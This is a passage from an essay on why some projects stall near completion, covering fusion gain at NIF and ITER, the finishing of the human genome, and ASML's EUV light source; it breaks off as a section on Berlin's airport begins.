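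The best gain on Wurzel and Hsu's list was 0.01 in 2013 and 0.03 in 2019. At that rate of improvement, breakeven would have come in the late 2030s. But the gain reached 0.09 in February 2021 and 0.69 that August, with the same laser energy of 1.9 MJ. The fuel had started to heat itself. Alpha particles from the first reactions warmed the surrounding fuel, which then reacted and produced more alpha particles. Below the threshold for this self-heating, better compression yields only a little more fusion, but just above it the same improvement can multiply the yield. The scientists had made progress in the years before 2021, though it had barely raised the gain.

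On 5 December 2022, 2.05 MJ of laser light released 3.15 MJ of fusion energy in the first controlled fusion experiment with a gain above 1. By April 2025, seven more shots had exceeded a gain of 1. The best, on 7 April 2025, released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The same design had released 5 MJ in February. The laboratory credits the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery, which means small imperfections can still reduce the yield by almost half.

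The design also removed one cause of the earlier trouble. The capsules are made of carbon with a little tungsten, which shields the fuel from X-rays that would heat it too soon. In older capsules, the tungsten sat in a layer with sharp edges. Simulations showed that the abrupt changes in density at those edges could set off instabilities that mix shell material into the fuel and cool it, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза*, 2026). In the new capsules, the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually. Two shots with the new capsules produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old design.

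NIF cannot currently repeat its record easily. Debris has damaged its optics, so operators lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 MJ to 1.9 MJ. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) blames delayed maintenance funding. Brunton, who directs the facility, expects an upgraded 2.6 MJ laser to start work in 2032 if it is funded, and to produce more than 30 MJ of fusion energy. That would be a gain of about 12.

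### How the finish line changes the distance

The December 2022 shot at NIF was a triumph or a very distant beginning, depending on which energy input is used to calculate the gain. The shot produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a gain of 1.54. Only about 0.25 MJ reached the capsule, and measured against that, the gain was around 10, according to Michael Campbell, who led NIF's construction until 1999. But the laser takes about 300 MJ of electricity from the grid for each shot, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, which makes the gain about 0.01.

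For the record shot of April 2025, the gain was 4.13 against the laser light and 0.03 against the electricity. Even that flatters it, because fusion energy arrives as heat and a power station turns only about 40% of heat into electricity. To generate just enough electricity for its own laser, a plant needs

laser efficiency × gain × 0.4 = 1.

NIF's laser turns about 0.7% of its electricity into light on the target, so a power plant using it would need a gain of about 360 to break even on electricity, or 87 times the record. With a laser that was 10% efficient, a gain of 25 would be enough, or six times the record. NIF's builders had no reason to economise on electricity, so the factor of six better reflects how much the physics has to improve. But the plant would also have to fire several times a second, day and night, and hit a fresh, nearly perfect capsule each time.

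The word "ignition" also has more than one definition. NIF achieved ignition by a criterion based on Lawson's in August 2021, when the burn began to spread through the fuel. It did not meet the US National Academies' definition, which requires more fusion energy than laser energy, until December 2022.

Gain figures for tokamaks also leave out a great deal. JET's gain of 0.63 includes the power that heats the plasma but not the electricity for its magnets. ITER's goal is a gain of 10, with 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, but it will not generate electricity.

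### ITER, SPARC and other projects in late 2026

ITER's partners, including China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, started building in 2010. They originally planned to switch the machine on in 2016 and run the experiments that would prove fusion power in 2020, according to Qubit's *Éveket késik az ITER, a világ legnagyobb fúziósenergia-reaktora, de megéri rá várni* (2024). In 2014, the outgoing director-general said that the project would not survive if its start were delayed even to 2025. The project has survived, and its current schedule has the first research operations in 2034, full magnetic energy in 2036 and deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039.

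Many of ITER's problems have little to do with plasma. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear* recounts that each partner insisted on making critical components, so six of them share the work on the magnets. It also reports that the cost rose from $18 billion to $32.4 billion. In late 2021, tests showed helium leaking from the vacuum vessel's thermal shield. Chlorine left over from silver plating and stresses from bending and welding had together cracked the cooling pipes. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports that ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and had to lift an installed module out of the reactor pit.

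Assembly has gone better since. By July 2026, workers had installed six of the nine modules of ITER's doughnut-shaped vessel, almost six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, and the last large piece of the vessel reached the site that autumn. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* gives mid-2027 as the target for installing the last module. Workers then have to weld the modules together and fit the internal components.

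Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a tokamak in Massachusetts, to try to avoid needing a machine as large as ITER. The power a tokamak can produce per cubic metre rises with roughly the fourth power of its magnetic field, and new superconductors allow much stronger magnets. In Wurzel and Hsu's projections, SPARC's confinement time is only about a fifth of ITER's, but its plasma is four times as dense, and the two machines' triple products are nearly the same.

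Commonwealth Fusion Systems once planned to have SPARC running in 2025. In July 2026, its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said that the machine was about 80% complete and that he had no update on the finishing date, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. That percentage covers only construction, so it doesn't measure how the plasma will behave once the machine is on. Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, expects SPARC to be the second machine, after NIF, to pass a gain of 1. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) expects SPARC's successor, ARC, to deliver 400 MW of electricity to the grid in the early 2030s. The company bases the 400 MW figure on simulations published in five peer-reviewed papers, which identify areas where it still needs data from SPARC.

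Other companies are pursuing different designs. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* counted 66 private projects in February 2026, when the American company Helion became the first private firm to demonstrate measurable deuterium-tritium fusion. Inertia Enterprises (2026) raised $450 million and licensed nearly 200 patents from Livermore to develop laser fusion for power plants. According to NNSA (2026), Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in New Mexico in August. None of these projects has yet matched JET's gain, let alone NIF's.

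In a 2023 survey that Qubit describes, more than half of fusion companies predicted a plant would supply the grid by 2035. But Pietro Barabaschi, who runs ITER, thought commercial use was unlikely by 2040 even if someone proved fusion viable immediately.

### Why it has taken so long

One explanation is that plasma has repeatedly escaped confinement in ways researchers did not expect. ZETA's neutrons came from an instability, and turbulence made heat leak out of early machines far faster than simple theory predicted. NIF is the best-documented example. Its researchers had the laser they wanted but still missed their goal by a factor of ten. They had simulated the implosions in great detail, but the simulations contained errors that only full-scale experiments could reveal. Reaching breakeven took another ten years, with a laser only slightly more powerful than the original design.

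Size mattered more for tokamaks. Heat leaks from the middle of a plasma to its edge, and if it spreads by a steady random drift, the time it takes grows with the square of the distance. A tokamak twice as wide in every direction would hold its heat about four times as long but have eight times the volume. ITER's plasma will fill 840 cubic metres, six times as much as in the largest tokamak now running. An experiment of that size takes decades and requires a treaty, so researchers learn slowly, and a flaw such as the cracked pipes delays the work by years. SPARC can be smaller because it has stronger magnets, which its builders could not have bought in the 1990s. Its results will show how much of the slow progress was unavoidable.

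Fusion power also faces serious materials and fuel problems, which a gain of 10 in ITER or SPARC would not solve. They cannot explain why tokamak gain stopped rising after 1997, because no machine has run long enough for them to matter. Neutrons carry away four fifths of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion and gradually weaken the metal they hit, and engineers have no source of such neutrons strong enough to test a wall for years of service. Tritium hardly exists in nature and decays with a half-life of about 12 years. The world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms, mostly from Canadian-type fission reactors. ARC, with a planned fusion power of 1.1 gigawatts, would burn about 60 kilograms a year if it ran continuously. A power plant would therefore have to breed its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons strike it.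 No fusion machine has yet done this to fuel itself.

Fusion researchers often blame the delay on a lack of money. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with five levels of funding. The planners expected the highest level to lead to a demonstration plant in 1990 and a moderate level to lead to one in 2005. At the lowest level, they thought a practical reactor might never arrive. Oil prices and the fusion budget both fell in the 1980s, and spending, adjusted for inflation, eventually dropped below the lowest level in the plan. Congress cut the programme by about a third in 1996, Princeton shut down TFTR the next year, and the United States left ITER for several years soon afterwards.

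This explanation accounts well for the flat line after TFTR. Governments had committed to TFTR and JET in the 1970s, amid fears about oil, and nobody finished a larger tokamak until JT-60SA opened in Japan in late 2023. Its European and Japanese builders designed it to support ITER, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur. In the quarter-century before it opened, the record could hardly rise much without a new machine. But underfunding does not show that the original plan's forecast was correct. The planners were asking for funds, and they assumed that each new machine would perform as designed. NIF was funded and its laser was built, yet it still missed its goal by a factor of ten, and ITER is late despite tens of billions of dollars in funding. Better funding would probably have brought a large tokamak forward by many years. It is much less clear that it would have produced a power plant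 by 1990 or 2005, because nobody had yet found out what would go wrong in a machine that size.

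## The last eight per cent of the human genome

The Human Genome Project was an international, publicly funded effort to read the sequence of the chemical letters A, C, G and T in human DNA. A full set of human chromosomes contains just over three billion of these letters. Work began in 1990 on a 15-year schedule. By October 1998 the laboratories had finished only about 6% of the sequence, but the American agencies leading the project brought the deadline forward by two years, to the end of 2003. They declared the sequence complete eight months before the new deadline.

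The genome's planners knew in advance what they might not finish, whereas fusion researchers often discovered problems only after building their machines. When the US National Human Genome Research Institute published the new deadline, a footnote defined the finished sequence as the DNA that laboratories could reliably clone and sequence with current technology. According to the footnote, this might not include other highly repetitive DNA or the centromeres, the narrow regions where fibres attach to pull chromosomes apart during cell division. Researchers needed until 2022 to read those regions and until 2023 to complete the Y chromosome.

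### What each announcement covered

From 2003 onwards, each share below is the length of the published sequence divided by the full length of the genome, now known to be about 3.117 billion letters including the Y chromosome.

| Date | Announcement | Share of the whole genome | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Working draft | about 85% | about 150,000 |
| April 2003 | "Complete" sequence | about 91% | fewer than 400 |
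| October 2004 | Scientific paper on the finished sequence | about 91% | 341 |
| March 2022 | Every chromosome except Y | 98% | none |
| August 2023 | Y chromosome | 100% | none |

The Human Genome Project announced the draft jointly with Celera Genomics, a rival company. The draft was missing about 15% of the genome (Reardon, 2021, *A complete human genome sequence is close*).

The project's own figure was much higher than 91%. *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004) puts coverage at about 99%, but only of euchromatin, the loosely packed DNA that contains nearly all the genes. The figure excludes the tightly packed remainder, called heterochromatin. The finished sequence was therefore missing about 1% of the euchromatin and about 9% of the whole genome.

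The number of gaps was also a poor guide to how much was missing. It fell by 99.8% between the draft and the 2004 paper, while the missing share of the genome fell only from about 15% to 9%. Researchers had closed many small gaps, and some of the remaining ones were millions of letters long. USINFO (2004), a US government news service, reported that experts thought closing them would take more research and new technologies.

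Little changed for more than a decade. Even with corrections up to 2019, the 2013 version of the reference genome still had 151 million unknown letters, and its centromeres contained computer-generated stand-ins for the real sequence.

### Why repeats stopped the assembly

The sequencing machines of the 1990s could read fewer than 1,000 letters of DNA at a time. Laboratories therefore broke many copies of the same DNA at random places, read the fragments, and used software to join those whose ends overlapped. This works well as long as each overlapping sequence occurs in only one place in the genome.

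Suppose the true sequence is ASTUBSTUCSTUD and a machine reads four letters at a time. STU occurs three times, and the fragments STUB and STUC both begin with it, so the software can't determine which of them should follow ASTU. It can build either the true sequence or ASTUCSTUBSTUD, which has B and C swapped. Both sequences break into the same ten four-letter fragments, so reading more fragments of that length will never settle the order. Reading five letters at a time would settle it, because ASTUB occurs only in the true sequence.

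Back-to-back repeats cause a further problem. ASTUSTUB contains two copies of STU and ASTUSTUSTUB contains three, but both yield the same five distinct fragments, so the software can only estimate the number of copies from how often each fragment appears.

In a human centromere, a unit of about 171 letters repeats thousands of times with small variations. The centromere of the X chromosome alone contains about 3.1 million letters of such DNA, according to *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome* (2020). A fragment of a few hundred letters from the middle could fit almost anywhere in that stretch.

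The project's procedure added two more obstacles. Laboratories copied long pieces of DNA in bacteria before sequencing them, and this method tended to lose repetitive pieces. The pieces also came from several people, and at some gaps the two sides came from people whose chromosomes had different structures there, so no sequence could correctly join them.

### Longer reads and an unusual cell line

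Two sequencing technologies eventually supplied the missing reads. Oxford Nanopore's instruments draw a strand of DNA through a tiny pore and infer the letters from changes in an electric current. Their "ultra-long" reads run from 100,000 to more than a million letters, enough to span many repeats. However, published error rates range from about 2% to more than 5%. Pacific Biosciences' HiFi method reads the same molecule repeatedly and combines the results. Its reads are only about 20,000 letters long, but about 99.9% of the letters are correct.

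Researchers needed both kinds of read because copies of a repeat can be almost identical. Two copies that differ in one letter per 1,000 have 20 differences over 20,000 letters. A HiFi read of that length contains about 20 errors, but a read with a 5% error rate contains about 1,000, enough to hide the differences.

*The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Telomere-to-Telomere (T2T) Consortium combined the two. (Telomeres are the ends of chromosomes.) Most HiFi errors are miscounts of runs of a single letter, such as AAA for AAAA, so the team first shortened every run to one letter. After correcting other small errors, it built a network using only exact overlaps between reads. Unrepeated stretches of DNA form simple lines in this network, and repeats form tangles. The team resolved most tangles by estimating how many times the path through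 the network should pass through each point, and used ultra-long reads to resolve many of the others.

The choice of cells made this easier. An ordinary human cell has two versions of each numbered chromosome, one from each parent. When software finds two slightly different stretches of DNA, they could be two copies of a repeat on one chromosome or the mother's and father's versions of the same place. The consortium avoided most of this confusion by using CHM13, a cell line from a complete hydatidiform mole, which is an abnormal growth that forms when a fertilised egg loses the mother's DNA and duplicates the father's. Its two chromosome sets are nearly identical, with a few thousand small differences and one large deletion. But CHM13 has two X chromosomes and no Y, so the Y sequence had to come from someone else.

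Progress was fast once suitable reads existed. An early study using long reads and a similar cell line closed or extended 55% of the gaps then left in the reference, according to *Unraveling the hidden complexity of cancer through long-read sequencing* (2025). *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (2024) reports that Adam Phillippy and Karen Miga founded the consortium in 2019. The consortium completed the X chromosome in 2020 and the other chromosomes, except Y, in 2022. Nurk and colleagues estimate about one error per 10 million letters, a thousand times better than the project's 1998 standard of one per 10,000.

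Even this sequence contains some guesswork. Cells carry hundreds of copies of the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of their protein-making machinery, in near-identical units of 45,000 letters. On chromosomes 13, 15 and 21, the ultra-long reads were too short to determine the order of the different variants of the unit. The team estimated the number of copies of each variant, grouped them in blocks, and labelled the result a model. All such units, including those on two chromosomes where the order was not a problem, make up only 0.3% of the sequence.

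Complete genomes are not yet routine. A later project sequenced 65 people from diverse populations and assembled 39% of their chromosomes from end to end, according to *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* (2026).

### What the missing DNA contained

The 2022 sequence added or corrected 238 million letters, or 8% of the genome. Short units repeated in and around the centromeres accounted for 76% of these letters. Another 19% were long stretches that occur in more than one place, and 4% belonged to the ribosomal units.

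About 182 million of the letters had no counterpart in the old reference. Repeats made up 92.4% of them, according to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*. The Y chromosome later added more than 30 million letters to the reference, over half of that chromosome's length. *Innovation focus in 2023* describes nearly half of the Y as alternating blocks of two repeating sequences.

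The new DNA in the 2022 sequence contained 1,956 predicted genes, but Nurk and colleagues expect only 99 of them to code for proteins. Those 99 are about 0.5% of all protein-coding genes, though the new DNA makes up roughly 6% of the genome. The old reference was therefore almost as useful as the new one to a medical researcher looking for a faulty protein, but far less useful for studying how chromosomes separate, because it lacked the centromeres.

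### Why it took 19 years

The missing tool explains most of the delay. As the STU example shows, no number of short fragments can determine the order around a long repeat, so spending more on the machines of 2003 would not have closed those gaps. The timing supports this explanation, since the consortium finished within three years of its founding, using reads that had only recently become available.

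Long-read sequencing might have arrived sooner if more people had wanted it. The 2003 sequence already served most users, who mainly wanted to compare many people's genes at low cost. The machines that took over the market in the following years met that demand with shorter reads, often 150 letters or fewer. The cost of sequencing a person's genome fell from roughly $100 million in 2001 to little more than $1,000 by the end of 2015, one of the fastest cost declines of any technology. The cheaper machines did almost nothing to close the largest gaps, because shorter reads make repeats harder to place. Nobody ran a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project to develop long reads, so we can't know how many years one would have saved.

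The delay counts as a last-stage stall, though a mild one. Informed people had judged the job nearly complete, and what remained took longer than the original project. Unlike the translation researchers of the 1950s, they had identified the hard part in advance, and the unfinished product was extremely useful. The consortium used the same basic method as researchers had in the 1990s, joining fragments by their overlaps, but its fragments were long enough for the method to work.

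### Kurzweil's argument from the first one per cent

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil draws the opposite lesson from the same project. In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) recalled sceptics saying, seven and a half years into the 15-year project, that it had finished only 1% and would fail. He replied that 1% doubled seven times is 100%, "and that is exactly what happened". Because output was doubling every year, the project was about halfway through its schedule when 1% of the work was done. He told O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, that it had been "right on schedule". He thought technology in general was near a similar 1% point, and that computers would pass human intelligence by 2027.

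His starting point, 1% after seven and a half years, is slightly off. The project had finished about 6% of the genome after eight years, so the total would have had to grow sixfold in about six months. If it had doubled every year, it would have passed 1% in early 1996, after less than five and a half years.

He is nearly right about the next period, though. The finished share rose from 6% in October 1998 to about 91% in April 2003, almost four doublings in four and a half years, or one every 14 months. At the pace of the first eight years, the project would have taken more than 130 years. Critics who assumed that pace would continue were badly wrong, and the project beat its original deadline by two years.

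This growth required deliberate effort. Bob Waterston, who directed one of the main sequencing centres, said in 2000 that progress by 1998 had been disappointing and that the centres had to expand greatly to produce the draft (Russo, *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*). They bought new and better sequencers. Waterston put the 1998 total at 10% rather than 6%, perhaps because he included unfinished sequence.

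Kurzweil's curve does not fit the last 9% of the genome. At one doubling every 14 months, the project would have finished that part in about two months, but it took 19 years, or 20 including the Y chromosome. Elsewhere Kurzweil treats the sequencing as complete "around 2003", with the more daunting task of understanding the genome beginning then.

Extrapolating from 1% to 100% assumes that the remaining letters are as easy to read as the earlier ones. This was roughly true between 6% and 91%, so buying more machines produced more finished sequence. But in the long repeats, more machines of the same kind only produced more copies of fragments that nobody could place in the genome.

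## The light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography

The chip industry paid for a long, focused project to build a brighter light source for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the kind of project that nobody ran for long-read DNA sequencing. By the end of 2010, the Dutch company ASML had an EUV machine that could print finer patterns in one exposure than any chip factory could, but its light source produced about a twentieth of the power that mass production required. Chipmakers had planned to start using EUV around then, but the first products made with it didn't go on sale until 2019.

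### Why chipmakers wanted 13.5 nanometres

Lithography puts the pattern on a chip. A machine shines light onto a patterned plate, called a mask or reticle, and projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. The factory removes the exposed resist, etches the surface underneath, and repeats the process for the next layer.

The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly

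*k* × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* depends on the process and is typically 0.3 to 0.4. The best earlier machines used 193-nanometre light and reached an aperture of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. If *k* is 0.32, their limit is about 46 nanometres. EUV machines have an aperture of only 0.33, but their 13.5-nanometre light brings the limit down to 13.

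Factories could already print finer patterns with the old light by splitting one layer into several exposures. This is slow, and each extra exposure has to line up with the others. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* estimates that one EUV exposure can replace three or four of these exposure cycles in the seven-nanometre chip generation.

Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The best mirrors are stacks of thin silicon and molybdenum layers that reflect at most about 70% of the light. They reach that figure at wavelengths near 13.5 nanometres, which is why developers settled on that wavelength in the late 1990s, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* (2013). After ten such mirrors, only 2.8% of the light is left. The mask and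 other losses reduce that to less than 1%, so the source has to be very bright.

### Seven wafers an hour

Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s. ASML started its own programme in 1997 under Jos Benschop, who forecast volume production for 2006. That year the company shipped its first two prototypes, to research centres in Belgium and New York State. According to the company history *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), the developers had expected the optics to be the hardest part, but the German manufacturer ZEISS soon solved that problem. The New York prototype printed full-size test chips in 2008, and on Christmas Eve 2010 the first pre-production machine produced light at a Samsung laboratory. Danny Brown, who now leads research on the source, recalls that early successes made his colleagues think the job might be easier than expected, and says they were wrong.

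In October 2012, ASML agreed to buy Cymer, the Californian company that made the source. By then, six pre-production machines had exposed more than 23,000 wafers at customers' sites. ASML (2012) described the sharpness and alignment of the patterns as good. But the sources delivered at most 11 watts, enough for seven wafers an hour. A factory needed about 100 an hour, a rate at which one machine would have exposed all 23,000 wafers in ten days.

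The light source fits the definition of a last-stage stall well, because nearly everything else worked and the shortfall could be measured with one number. Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* calls the source by far the main reason that production began almost a decade late. There were other reasons too. Benschop points out that chipmakers had to develop resists, masks and design software, and that they needed one or two chip generations to learn to use the machine.

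### What a weak source costs

Each wafer needs a fixed amount of light. In the standard test that Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, describes, the machine exposes 96 rectangles of 26 by 33 millimetres at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre. That comes to 824 square centimetres and 16.5 joules, about what a ten-watt bulb uses in under two seconds. If *P* is the power in watts that reaches the wafer, and *t* is the time in seconds spent moving wafers and stepping between rectangles, then

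wafers per hour = 3,600 / (*t* + 16.5/*P*).

Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues estimate in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* that a 200-watt source puts about 0.55 watts on the wafer. Exposing a wafer therefore takes 30 seconds. With five seconds more for movement, the machine handles 103 wafers an hour. With a 20-watt source, exposure takes five minutes and the rate falls to 12. The same calculation gives between six and seven wafers an hour at 11 watts and about 330 at 1,000 watts. These results are very close to ASML's figures, though the match is partly luck because doses and machine speeds have changed.

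The formula also shows that output depends more strongly on the light source's power when that power is low. Below 200 watts, the machine spends nearly all its time exposing wafers, so halving the power roughly halves the output. Raising the power from 200 to 2,000 watts would increase output only a little more than fourfold, because moving each wafer would then take longer than exposing it.

Suppose an EUV machine costs a hypothetical $100 million and runs 90% of the time for five years. At 100 wafers an hour, the purchase price adds $25 to each exposure. At seven an hour, it adds $362, and each wafer goes through lithography dozens of times. The competing 193-nanometre machines handled about 200 wafers an hour. Even if a layer needed four exposures, one of these machines could complete it on 50 wafers an hour, seven times as many as the EUV machine. Although the EUV machine printed better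 patterns, it was so slow that a factory had no reason to buy one except to practise using it.

### Exploding tin

The source makes its light from molten tin. A vibrating nozzle breaks a jet of the tin into tiny drops, which merge into larger ones about 27 micrometres across, roughly a third the width of a human hair. The larger drops fly through a vacuum chamber at 80 metres a second, 1.6 millimetres apart, so 50,000 pass every second.

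Two laser pulses hit each droplet. The first and weaker one, called the pre-pulse, spreads the droplet into a thin target about 400 micrometres wide, to match the main beam. Without the pre-pulse, the droplet would cover less than 0.5% of the main beam's area, and most of the laser light would miss it. The main pulse comes from a powerful carbon dioxide laser and turns the tin into a plasma, which gives off EUV light in all directions.

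A curved mirror called the collector catches part of this light. It is a section of an ellipsoid with the plasma at one focus, so it focuses the light at the other, and the light passes through a small opening into the rest of the machine. In the 250-watt source, the laser delivers 21,500 watts to the tin, so just over 1% of that power becomes usable light. About one part in 30,000 of the laser's power reaches the wafer.

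The collector mirror has to stay clean while facing 50,000 small explosions a second. Low-pressure hydrogen in the chamber slows the tin ions before they hit the mirror. Hydrogen atoms also react with tin on the mirror to form stannane, a gas that pumps remove. But stannane can break down on its way out and leave tin on the mirror again. More power makes the problem worse, because the plasma heats the hydrogen and thins it where it has to protect the mirror.

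According to Fomenkov's figures, the collector mirror on machines with an 80-watt source lost 0.6% of its reflectivity per billion pulses, or about 2.6% per day of continuous firing, and took 120 hours to replace. ASML's engineers had to reduce this damage while roughly tripling the source's power. On the 250-watt machines, the mirror lost 0.15% per billion pulses and took 28 hours to replace.

The source also had to be precise. The blast from one droplet can deform or deflect the next, so brighter plasmas require faster droplets with more space between them. The total light on each part of the wafer may vary by only about half a per cent, so the source runs below full power and keeps a reserve to make up for weak pulses.

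### From 10 watts to 250

Before any customer had a pre-production machine running, Cymer reported that it had shipped a source capable of 75 watts, according to IEEE Spectrum's *I believe in EUVL, I do I do!*. The sources that customers used in 2011 gave about 10. ASML at one point expected 250 watts in 2013, and in October 2012 it was still aiming for 105 watts in time for chip production in 2014. This is what the source actually delivered:

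| Date | Source power | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10 W | Customers' sites |
| 2012 | 30 W | Laboratory |
| Early 2013 | 55 W | Laboratory |
| Mid-2014 | 40 W, later 80 and 100 W | First machines of the next model, the NXE:3300 |
| Around the start of 2016 | 210 W for one hour | Modified machine at ASML |
| July 2017 | 250 W | ASML's announcement |
| End of 2017 | 250 W | Machines shipped to customers |
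| 2019 | 250 W | Volume production |

The light source's power rose 25-fold in six years, doubling about every 16 months. Laboratory results were about two years ahead of the machines customers could buy, which helps explain why the company promised more than its machines delivered.

Fomenkov and colleagues explain the gain. In the earliest customer sources, the droplet itself acted as one of the laser's mirrors, so the laser fired when a droplet passed. This was simple and self-timing, but it limited the power and control of the pulse. The engineers replaced this design with a small laser that produced a precisely shaped pulse, followed by a chain of amplifiers that strengthened it. They also added the pre-pulse. Between 2011 and the 250-watt source, the laser power on the tin grew from 8,000 to 21,500 watts, and the share of that power converted to EUV light rose from 0.8% to 6%. The share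 of the light held in reserve for weak pulses fell from 45% to 10%.

Multiplying these gains gives a factor of 33, somewhat more than the actual increase, presumably because other losses grew. None of the three would have been enough alone. The largest, a 7.5-fold gain in the tin's efficiency, would have raised a 10-watt source to only 75 watts.

The developers never had to abandon the tin and carbon dioxide lasers they had chosen in 2006, but the pre-pulse took more than routine engineering. Cymer showed early results with it in 2011, and the engineers then needed years of simulations and experiments to find the best target shape. IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening* reports that Michael Lercel of ASML credited the rapid gains around 2015 to understanding that physics. Unlike the fusion shots at NIF, the source had no threshold to cross, so each improvement immediately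 produced more light.

While 100 watts was still out of reach, Cymer's chief executive, Bob Akins, predicted that going from 100 to 250 watts would be mainly engineering and easier to schedule, according to *EUV sources*, from the trade site optics.org. He was roughly right. By early 2016, ASML expected to reach 250 watts by the end of that year and production around 2018. It reached 250 watts about seven months late and production about a year late.

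### Who paid, and for what

ASML had underestimated the source and left it largely to its suppliers. It became more involved at the start of 2011, and in 2013 it completed the purchase of Cymer, for which it had offered €1.95 billion. The purchase put the people who built the source in the same company as those who built the rest of the machine. But the source's power had already risen about fivefold in the laboratory before the deal closed, so ownership did not start the improvement.

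Three customers' investment in ASML in 2012 did less to rescue EUV than popular accounts often suggest. Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised ASML €1.38 billion for research over five years and bought 23% of its shares for €3.85 billion. ASML returned the share money to its other shareholders, so none of it paid for research. Of Intel's €829 million for research, €553 million was for machines to handle larger, 450-millimetre wafers, a format the industry later dropped. ASML (2012) also said the programme was meant to speed up EUV technology "beyond this current generation", due in the second half of the decade.

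The customers' research money therefore did less to rescue the 2012 light source than it seems, and may have mattered more as a commitment. Intel also agreed to order development and production machines in advance. It hoped the deal would bring the new technologies forward by up to two years (Intel, 2012). A supplier is more likely to keep spending on a late product when its largest customers own part of the company and have promised to buy. Other suppliers invested too. Trumpf, the German company that makes the carbon dioxide lasers, announced an $80 million factory for them in 2015, when ASML and Cymer had already shown that 250 watts was feasible.

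Spending more money worked here partly because engineers knew what to spend it on. They needed more laser power, a better target and a cleaner mirror, and they could measure progress on each within days. It also helped that chipmakers had no cheaper way to print such fine patterns in one exposure.

### The sceptics

Informed people doubted for years that the source would ever be good enough. Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) describes "severe doubt" that anyone could reach 250 watts. Bernie Meyerson of IBM said that ASML's prototype in Albany "looks like you rolled an electromagnet through an automotive junkyard". Benschop remembers customers at the industry's main conference publicly comparing ASML's old promises with its results.

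Chris Mack, a lithography expert, bet his Lotus sports car that nobody would submit a paper on EUV to that conference in 2011, but the conference held a whole series of sessions on it. His complaint about the field was sounder. He said that people avoided criticism because they feared the technology would lose its funding if others doubted it, so they tended to gloss over problems. Cymer's 75 watts is a good example of this tendency.

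Mack later made a stronger argument that didn't depend on whether 250 watts was possible. Chips could shrink through only a few more generations, and factories were getting by with multiple exposures, so a source that arrived too late would have no market. "Time is the enemy of EUV," he said in early 2016. He also saw a "glimmer of hope", because chips were shrinking more slowly, which might give EUV time to catch up. That is more or less what happened. By 2018 Samsung and TSMC were satisfied with the machines' productivity, although the machines were available only about 90% of the time and factories expected 95% from older machines. Samsung's Galaxy Note10 phones, the first products with chips made this way, came out in 2019.

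### EUV machines in 2026

ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines for chip production. Its current sources deliver about 600 watts. DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026) reports that the latest standard model processes 230 wafers an hour. A version that handles 260 is due in early 2027. The company expects to build about 65 standard EUV machines this year, up from 44 in 2025. Demand for AI chips is so strong that ASML (2026) does not expect its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to satisfy its customers.

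In February 2026 ASML announced that it had run a light source at 1,000 watts under the conditions customers require, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026). The source fires at 100,000 droplets a second, using two pulses to shape each droplet before the main pulse. No machine on sale has it yet. Tom's Hardware expects it in 2030 or later, after ASML has also developed a new droplet generator and a better way to remove debris (*ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*).

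Competitors are still far behind ASML. A Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt prototype source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. That is about where Cymer was in 2011 or 2012. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* that some American investors are backing particle accelerators as a light source instead, but that ASML is staying with tin.

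ASML's next type of machine, High-NA, has a wider aperture of 0.55 and can print features of about eight nanometres. In 2022 the company expected factories to use it for volume production in 2025. Intel and Samsung now plan to start in 2028, and TSMC in 2030 or 2031.

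## Berlin's airport and software projects that stay 90 per cent complete

The engineers who built the EUV light source could measure most of their remaining work in watts, but the builders of Berlin Brandenburg Airport had no such measure. Construction started in September 2006, and the opening was planned for 3 June 2012. The airport company called it off about four weeks before that date, and the airport did not open until 31 October 2020. Finishing it took more than eight years, after less than six years of building.

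The airport needed no scientific advance. Other cities already had terminals with smoke extraction, automatic doors and sprinklers, though Berlin's were unusually complicated.

### What was wrong in 2012

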